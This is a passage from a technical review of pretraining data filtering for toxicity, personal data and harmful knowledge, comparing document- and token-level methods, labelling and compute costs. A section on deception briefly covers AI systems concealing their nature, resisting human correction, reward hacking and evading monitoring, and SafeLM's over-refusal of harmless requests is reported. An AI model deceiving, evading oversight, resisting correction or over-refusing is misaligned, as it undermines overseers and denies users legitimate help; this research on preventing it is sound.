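Korbak and colleagues compared filtering with four methods that keep undesirable text in the training data. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to reduce three things: toxic language, personal data, and violations of a style guide for Python code. Every method started from scores for single sentences (or lines, in the case of code), but the methods then acted on different units:

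| Method | Unit it acts on | What happens to low-scoring text |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Document | The developer drops the document if its average score is too low |
| Conditional training | Sentence | The model trains on it after a marker that means "bad" |
| Unlikelihood loss | Sentence | Training lowers the probability of each token |
| Reward-weighted regression | Sentence | The sentence counts for less in the loss |
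| Advantage-weighted regression | Token | Each token's weight depends on how the sentence's score compares with a prediction made at that token |

In conditional training, good sentences get their own marker, and the developer puts that marker at the start of the input when using the model. This method gave the best overall balance between reducing undesirable text and staying similar to GPT-3. The researchers used that similarity as a proxy for general ability. The average toxicity score of the model's writing fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training, a reduction of more than 90%.

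Filtering achieved lower scores than conditional training only on Python style. A plausible reason is that programmers tend to be consistent, so a badly formatted file is often bad throughout. Dropping the whole file then wastes little good code, whereas dropping a web page because of one abusive sentence may discard a lot of polite text.

These comparisons change both the unit and the treatment, so they don't show that conditional training worked because it acted on sentences. Korbak and colleagues also found that conditional training worked substantially better with a marker before each sentence than with one marker at the start of each document, the approach earlier researchers had used. This finding does bear on granularity, because only the unit changed.

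With marking, unlike removal, the model still learns to write the bad sentences. Wang and colleagues point out that someone with access to the weights could manipulate the markers to bring the behaviour back.

### Rewriting and tagging unsafe documents

Maini and colleagues also kept information from unsafe documents when they trained SafeLM, but mostly by rewriting the documents. They had a language model turn mildly or moderately unsafe pages into lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain what is harmful about the subject. One web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then rewrote those dialogues as articles on ethics.

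The researchers added these materials one at a time. At each stage they trained the model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with the safest rating | 43.8% |
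| Safest documents plus rewritten unsafe ones | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus articles on ethics | 20.0% |
| Plus tags on unsafe text | About 8% |

Strict document filtering made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think the model never learned how to respond to unsafe material because it had never seen any. The filter also removed much ordinary knowledge, since even a minimal safety concern kept a page from getting the safest rating, and this loss may have affected the model in other ways. Before the mathematics training, all the models compared refused nearly every harmful request, so they differed in how well their refusals lasted through that training.

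The tags resemble Korbak and colleagues' markers but are less precise. The researchers inserted warning tokens, amounting to 5% of the sequence length, at random positions in text that their filter had rated unsafe. The tokens indicate that something nearby is unsafe, but not which sentence is harmful. During generation, a search procedure can look one token ahead and discard the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a warning token. Adding the tags only during later fine-tuning worked much worse, with about 30% of harmful requests succeeding.

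Two later tests make the overall result look less impressive. O'Brien and colleagues attacked several of these models and found that the filtered versions didn't consistently withstand fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. The filtered models also produced the unwanted behaviour when prompts contained examples of it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless requests that sounded sensitive, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for the paper's own small models. Some of SafeLM's safety may therefore come from refusing too much.

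### Adding reflections to harmful documents

Minder and colleagues kept the harmful documents and added short reflections to them. They used SafeLM's classifier to find harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of a 500-billion-token corpus, and chose an equal amount of other text. A language model then wrote a first-person reflection for each document, based on a written set of values. The reflections averaged 53 tokens. They inserted each one at a random point in its document, after a special token that marks the assistant speaking, and trained 3-billion-parameter models on both the documents and the reflections.

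One comparison model had the same harmful documents in its training data, but with the loss masked on every token in them, which is equivalent to document-level filtering without replacing the lost text. After identical post-training, the models trained with reflections from the start of pretraining did better than this baseline at answering questions about the written values, handling moral dilemmas and resisting attempts to extract harmful answers. General abilities were about the same.

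Masking the harmful documents had little effect on the model's values. In the priorities inferred from the dilemmas, the filtered and unfiltered models both put learning and creativity first, while the models trained with reflections from the start put truthfulness and justice first. These rankings come from small models choosing between two actions, so they may not predict how an assistant would act.

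The filtered baseline is also a poor proxy for an accurate filter. When a stronger model reassessed 975 of the documents the classifier had rated most harmful, it labelled 61% benign. Filtering therefore removed many harmless documents, such as safety data sheets and source code.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the harmful documents themselves were useful. In smaller models with 1.7 billion parameters, they masked the harmful documents but still trained on the reflections in them. These models did about as well as an unmodified model on questions about the written values and resisted attacks only slightly better. Training on both the documents and the reflections gave better results.

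This is a reason to be cautious about masking the quotation in Document B and training only on the criticism. Wang and colleagues found that masking helped a model recognise toxic text, but in Minder and colleagues' experiment, learning from comments on masked text did little to change which actions a model chose. The two experiments aren't closely comparable, though, because Minder and colleagues also masked the benign parts of each harmful document.

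Reflections improved results on the dilemmas by about 2 percentage points over the unmodified model at the smaller scale and by 18 at the larger one. Experiments on small models may therefore miss effects on behaviour that matter in large ones, so there is reason for caution about the results from the smaller models used by Wang and colleagues and by Korbak and colleagues. The benefit also depended on post-training with answers written in the same voice as the reflections.

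### Which comparisons isolate granularity

Few of these comparisons change the unit and keep the treatment the same:

| Comparison | Does the unit change? | Does the treatment change? |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues: one marker per document or per sentence | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues: dropping toxic documents or only their toxic and doubtful sentences | Yes | No |
| Rathi and Radford: dropping documents or removing tokens | Yes | Slightly, because placeholders remain |
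| Rathi and Radford: dropping documents or masking tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Korbak and colleagues: filtering or conditional training | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues: deleting or masking sentences | No | Yes |
| Maini and colleagues: dropping or rewriting documents | No | Yes |
| Minder and colleagues: masking harmful documents or adding reflections | No | Yes |
| Li and colleagues: more or less 4chan text | No | No, only the amount of toxic text |

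The effect of using a finer unit differed across the first three rows. It helped when the developer marked bad text, made no difference to recognition when the developer deleted toxic text, and greatly improved refusals when the developer removed medical text. The third result is the least certain evidence about granularity, because Rathi and Radford's two filters used different classifiers and removed different amounts of medical text. A stricter document filter might have left the model as unfamiliar with medicine as the token filter did.

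For toxic language, how developers treat the toxic text seems to matter more than whether they filter by document, sentence or token. Removing only the toxic sentences keeps the harmless text around them, but the training data has to include toxic text in some form for a model to become better at recognising it. Working with smaller units is still useful because developers can treat each part of a document in the way that suits it.

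### Deception and other dispositions

No published experiment appears to compare document-level and finer filtering for dispositions such as deception or seeking power. Rathi and Radford hypothesize that their results extend to filters against misalignment, such as those that remove stories about AI systems turning against people or information that would help a model evade monitoring. They didn't test this, and the differences between medicine and toxicity are a reason to doubt it.

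Minder and colleagues measured deception. In one dilemma, a person asks an AI directly about its true nature, which the AI can disclose or conceal. Models trained with reflections from the start showed some of their largest improvements on deception. But the unmodified model did best on dilemmas about resisting correction by humans. The filtered baseline masked whole documents, so these results don't measure the effect of a span filter.

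Finer filtering may also be harder to apply to deception than to insults. A lie such as "I have checked the accounts and everything is in order" contains nothing suspicious, and a reader may learn only from a later chapter that it was false. A classifier that scores sentences one at a time would miss it. One that scores the whole story could detect the deception, but the filter would still need a rule for whether to remove the tokens in the lie, the plan behind it, or the scene in which it succeeds. The documents about reward hacking changed models' behaviour without containing any examples of cheating, so removing only the sentences that show bad conduct could miss much of the text that shapes a model's disposition.

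Sometimes even a single token is too large a unit to filter. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* fine-tuned models on risky financial, medical and sports advice written in a particular style, such as German or Shakespearean prose. The goal was to teach the models the style but not the recklessness. A filter could not have removed one and kept the other, because the same tokens carried both.

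Before this fine-tuning, they instead taught a model with 120 billion parameters that bad behaviour belongs to a context marked by a special token. They then included the token in the instructions during fine-tuning and left it out afterwards. In one version, the model gave misaligned answers 17% of the time on average on tests unlike the fine-tuning data, including some on deception, compared with 41% for a model without the preparation. The model still picked up the writing styles to some degree. The method didn't work reliably in models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Instructions resembling those used in fine-tuning could also bring back some of the bad behaviour even without the token.

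## What labels cost and how their errors matter at each granularity

A filter can treat the harmful passage in Document A differently from the rest of the page only if a classifier can find that passage. Training the classifier requires examples with the harmful tokens labeled, and few such examples exist.

### Why tokens are harder to label than documents

Labelling a 2,000-token page as harmful or harmless takes one decision, while labelling its tokens takes up to 2,000, or at least a decision about where each harmful passage starts and ends. Many of these token-level decisions have no clear answer. In a dangerous recipe, for example, a labeller could reasonably mark only the chemicals and quantities, or every word of the instructions.

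Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, studied the same problem in filters that screen a chatbot's answer as the chatbot writes it. They call token labels prohibitively expensive, and also subjective, because whether a token is harmful often depends on distant text. A change in safety policy can force developers to label everything again. For one of their tests, they had people mark the unsafe tokens in only 300 answers, chosen because the unsafe parts were easy to locate. Two detectors trained on token labels tended to interrupt answers before anything unsafe appeared, which suggests they reacted to single words.

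### From features to token labels

Rathi and Radford got token labels without marking tokens by hand. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that helps researchers interpret a language model. The language model represents each token internally as a list of numbers, h, and the autoencoder rewrites this list as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once:

z = σ(W₁(h − b)), ĥ = W₂z + b.

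Here z holds the strength of each feature, ĥ is the original list rebuilt from those features, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and W₁, W₂ and b are learned during training. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject.

The researchers took a public autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's Gemma 2 9B. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another judged which descriptions were medical. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical ones. They then labelled tokens in three steps:

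1. Mark a token as medical if at least two medical features are unusually strong on it (four standard deviations above their mean).
2. Mark a token next to a marked one if at least one medical feature is active on it at all.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no more tokens.

Requiring two features in the first step reduces false alarms, because a broad health feature can also be active on ordinary biochemistry. The second step extends the labels from keywords to whole phrases. The researchers chose the cut-offs mostly by looking at the results, and they acknowledge that the labels contain systematic errors.

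Running a 9-billion-parameter model over a whole pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so they labelled only a sample from 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers and the rest web pages. They trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, from these documents.

### A small classifier with context on both sides

The word "virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term, and the words that show which one is meant may come after it. An ordinary language model uses only earlier text, so Rathi and Radford trained two small language models, one predicting text from left to right and the other from right to left. They joined the two models' internal vectors for each token and fitted a linear classifier to the joined vectors.

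| Underlying model | F1 on test tokens |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, a general model with 395 million parameters | 0.812 |
| Model trained to fill in hidden words, 65 million parameters | 0.834 |
| Two-direction pair, 61 million parameters each | 0.880 |
| The same pair, with medical papers as half its training text | 0.877 |
| Larger pair, 113 million parameters each | 0.885 |
| Final pair, 224 million parameters each | 0.894 |

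The smallest pair beat ModernBERT with less than a third as many parameters, so a token classifier can be small if its developers train it on the right kind of text. The researchers also filtered a corpus with each classifier, removing 20% of tokens each time. The more accurate classifiers gave a better trade-off between medical and other knowledge.

The document classifier, fitted to the same final pair using labels from Claude Sonnet 4, had a test F1 of 0.941, compared with 0.894 for the token classifier. These scores don't show which is the better filter, because the token score measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels and the document score measures agreement with Claude's. Each score therefore depends on how consistent its labels are. The document classifier also had an easier task, because it didn't have to decide where a passage ends. Even a perfect document classifier would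 discard the benign text in every document it dropped.

F1 also depends on how common the harmful class is in the test data. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful tokens and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones:

| Share of tokens that are harmful | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.90 |
| 15% | 61% | 0.73 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.15 |

The classifier is equally good in every row. A token classifier with an F1 of 0.9 on balanced data could therefore remove more benign text than harmful text when its target is as rare as weapons knowledge.

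Tyagi and colleagues ran into this problem with their method of finding private data, which marks spans that a reference model predicts poorly and so needs no trained classifier. On credentials in code, it ranked characters well, with an AUROC of 0.900 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But its F1 at a fixed threshold was only 0.471, because any threshold that caught the credentials also masked too much ordinary code.

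### How wrong labels weaken a filter

To measure the effect of labelling errors, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their best classifier's decisions, from medical to non-medical or the reverse, and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. If the classifier's accuracy is a and the flip rate is r, then

error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

Their classifier had an accuracy of 0.89, so its error rate was already 11%. Flipping 10% of its decisions raises this to about 19%.

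The compute slowdown on medical text fell as a power law in the error rate, so doubling the error rate from 10% to 20% reduces the slowdown by the same factor as doubling it from 20% to 40%. The first few percentage points of error therefore weaken the filter most, and further errors have little effect on a filter that is already poor.

Randomly flipping labels is a simplified model of classifier error because it spreads mistakes evenly, leaving about ten separate tokens unfiltered in a 100-token harmful passage. A real classifier is more likely to miss a whole passage because the vocabulary is unfamiliar. The model would then train on one complete set of instructions rather than on scattered tokens from every subject. The experiment can't show which kind of error contributes more to a dangerous capability.

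A developer with an unreliable classifier can lower its threshold, which catches more harmful tokens but also removes more benign ones. A large enough model may still learn the benign subjects from what remains, while the harmful material becomes too rare to learn. Rathi and Radford trained models of several sizes at different thresholds, masking the loss on the removed tokens. Lower thresholds gave a better trade-off as the models grew, but also made them somewhat worse at everything.

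The researchers conclude that even bad classifiers can make good filters given enough compute. Their evidence is indirect, because this experiment varied the threshold of their best classifier, not its quality. A low threshold also requires spare data, since the model has to learn benign subjects from less text. For narrow targets, this tradeoff may be worthwhile. O'Brien and colleagues found that their biology filters could remove a lot of benign text with little damage, and concluded that removing too little is the more common problem.

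### Coarse labels and weak labellers

Token classifiers can also learn from labels on larger units. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or whole documents, then gave each token its sentence's or document's label. Under document labels, "the" in a medical paper counts as medical. Classifiers trained on these labels did only slightly worse than one trained on token labels when tested against the autoencoder's token labels. Filters built from them were also slightly worse, and that gap widened in larger models.

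This probably works because the mistakes cancel out. The word "the" is about as common in medical documents as in others, so the classifier learns that it is weak evidence. "Catheter" appears mostly in medical documents. The mistakes wouldn't cancel out if benign text regularly accompanied the harmful text. For instance, if every document that quotes a slur counts as harmful, the classifier could learn that words condemning the slur are harmful too.

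Fang and colleagues took a similar shortcut with a sparse autoencoder. They recorded each feature's highest activation in every labelled conversation and scored the feature by

s = (mean in unsafe conversations − mean in safe ones) / (sum of the two standard deviations).

They kept the highest-scoring features, typically 32, and used them to score single tokens. On chatbot answers, this method reached an average F1 of 84.3%, compared with 77.0% for the best detector trained on token labels. These figures measure whether the detector flagged the right answers, not whether it marked the right tokens, so they don't show how well it would cut passages out of a training document.

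In another experiment, Rathi and Radford tested whether a strong classifier can outperform the weak one that labelled its training data. They trained a weak classifier, built on a 13-million-parameter pair, on up to half of their labelled data and used it to label the other half. They then trained a strong classifier, built on the 224-million-parameter pair, on those labels alone. The strong classifier did better than the weak one at classifying tokens but was consistently worse at classifying documents.

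Rathi and Radford don't establish why label errors do less harm at the token level. One possible reason is that the token classifier had millions of labels to learn from and the document classifier only tens of thousands, so random mistakes could average out better for tokens. If the result holds for other subjects, token labels are harder to get right than document labels, but errors in them do less harm. This would matter most to developers of the strongest models, who may have no stronger model to label their data. Rathi and Radford's labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained.

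### When the most accurate classifier makes a worse filter

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate classifier that Chen and colleagues tested on artificial documents, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier reached 0.94. Claude cost too much to run on the whole corpus, so they used it only as a second step after the small classifier. This two-step filter slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions, while the small classifier alone lowered it.

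Besides the mismatch between artificial and real documents, Chen and colleagues suggest that a short written definition leaves out distinctions that a classifier can learn from labelled examples. How the two steps combine could also matter. If the second step can only clear documents that the first has flagged, it may reduce false alarms but cannot catch a passage that the first step missed.

Rathi and Radford found the opposite, that more accurate classifiers made better filters. Their test tokens came from the same collection of web pages that they filtered, which may explain the difference. Test accuracy is informative only if the test resembles the corpus, so a test for mixed-content documents needs to include long, mostly benign pages with a harmful passage.

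A filter's measured accuracy can change with the test documents. O'Brien and colleagues first tested their word list on a collection of mostly scientific papers, where its precision was 58%. When they added web pages labelled by a language model, precision fell to 44%, while recall stayed at 98%. In eleven settings, Tyagi and colleagues compared AUROCs on validation data with AUROCs on the data they wanted to filter. The two differed by at most 0.03 in nine settings, but in one, which involved finding statements that a privacy policy prohibited, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.53, barely above chance.

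Developers also need to check the documents that a filter keeps. Chen and colleagues read samples of flagged text and confirmed that it matched their target, which is evidence of good precision but not of good recall. Missed passages are much harder to find. If one kept document in 10,000 contains a harmful passage, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Developers need to look especially hard at documents that scored just below the threshold, or plant known harmful passages in ordinary pages and count how many the filter finds. Tyagi and colleagues recommend testing the trained model separately, because a classifier's accuracy doesn't determine what the model learns.

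### What it costs to run a classifier

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running a classifier takes about two. If the classifier processes the whole training corpus once,

filtering cost / training cost ≈ 2P꜀ / 6Pₘ = P꜀ / 3Pₘ,

where P꜀ is the number of parameters in the classifier and Pₘ the number in the model. Rathi and Radford's final pair has 448 million parameters in total. By this estimate, running it costs about 8% as much as training their largest model, 2% as much as training a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.15% as much as training one with 100 billion. Training the pair itself took about 12% as much compute as training their largest model, but a developer pays that only once.

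The document classifier used the same pair as the token classifier, so it took about as much compute to run. Recording which tokens to remove takes one bit per token, which adds about 3% to the size of a corpus that stores each token in four bytes.

Labelling can take more compute than filtering, even at the document level. In O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline, about two thirds of the compute went to having language models label documents or write artificial ones, less than a third to running the filter, and about 2% to training the classifier.

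Large classifiers can require much more compute. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a search for factual web pages in which an 8-billion-parameter classifier found useful documents that a smaller one had rejected. Running the larger classifier on the entire corpus would have taken more than 200,000 processor-hours. The model being trained uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so by the formula above, the classifier would need almost 90% as much compute per token as training.

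Yandex instead ran cheaper filters first, so the large classifier processed only about 5% of the corpus. This cut the cost more than tenfold and kept about 95% of the relevant documents. The early filters had to pass nearly all relevant documents, because later stages can't recover documents that earlier ones reject.

### A two-stage filter

A similar arrangement would make it cheaper to combine document and token filtering. A cheap classifier would first give every document a score. The developer would drop documents with very high scores, keep those with very low scores, and send only the rest to a token classifier. The share of harmful tokens removed would be

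recall = d + m × r,

where d is the share of harmful tokens in dropped documents, m is the share in documents sent to the token classifier, and r is the token classifier's own recall.

This example reuses the invented corpus of 100 million tokens, 2 million of them harmful. The first stage drops the documents that are 80% harmful (1 million tokens). It sends the token classifier all documents that are 20% harmful (2 million tokens) or 5% harmful (8 million), 20 million of the 40 million tokens in documents that are 1% harmful, and, by mistake, 4 million tokens of harmless documents. The token classifier catches 90% of the harmful tokens it processes. The table compares the results for two false-alarm rates on benign tokens.

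| Design | Tokens sent to the token classifier | Harmful tokens removed | Benign tokens lost, 10% false alarms | Benign tokens lost, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every document at least 5% harmful | 0 | 1.6 million | 9.4 million | 9.4 million |
| Token classifier on everything | 100 million | 1.8 million | 9.8 million | 0.98 million |
| Two stages | 34 million | 1.7 million | 3.5 million | 0.53 million |

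The first row assumes that the filter knows each document's harmful share exactly, so a real document filter would do worse. A token classifier with a 10% false-alarm rate wastes slightly more benign text than this idealized filter, so finer filtering saves benign text only if false alarms are rare. The two-stage filter reduces this waste by keeping most harmless documents away from the token classifier, and it needs about a third as much token-level processing. It removes slightly less harmful text because the first stage misses some documents that contain very little of it.

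The design depends on a first stage that can detect short harmful passages. If it averaged scores over each document and missed all the 1% documents and half of the 5% ones, recall would fall from 85% to 67%, and even a perfect token classifier could raise it only to 70%. A count of listed terms or the highest score in any window would be safer than a mean. The threshold for dropping a whole document should also be high, so that an article criticising a hateful statement reaches the token classifier, which can separate the quotation from the criticism.

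The two thresholds affect each other, so a developer should choose them together. *CascadeFilter* (2026) does this for a system that selects records matching a query. A small model first examines short extracts and then, if necessary, the full document, and only the remaining records go to an expensive model. However, the system can only keep or reject whole records.

No published experiment appears to have tested a document filter followed by a token classifier for harmful pretraining data. Dolma uses a similar but simpler rule for personal data, replacing telephone numbers or addresses in documents that contain only a few and dropping documents that contain many. O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline is also similar and could be adapted for a first test. Their word list already sends only about 8% of pretraining documents to a classifier, which researchers could replace with one that drops the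 most harmful documents and removes single passages from the others.
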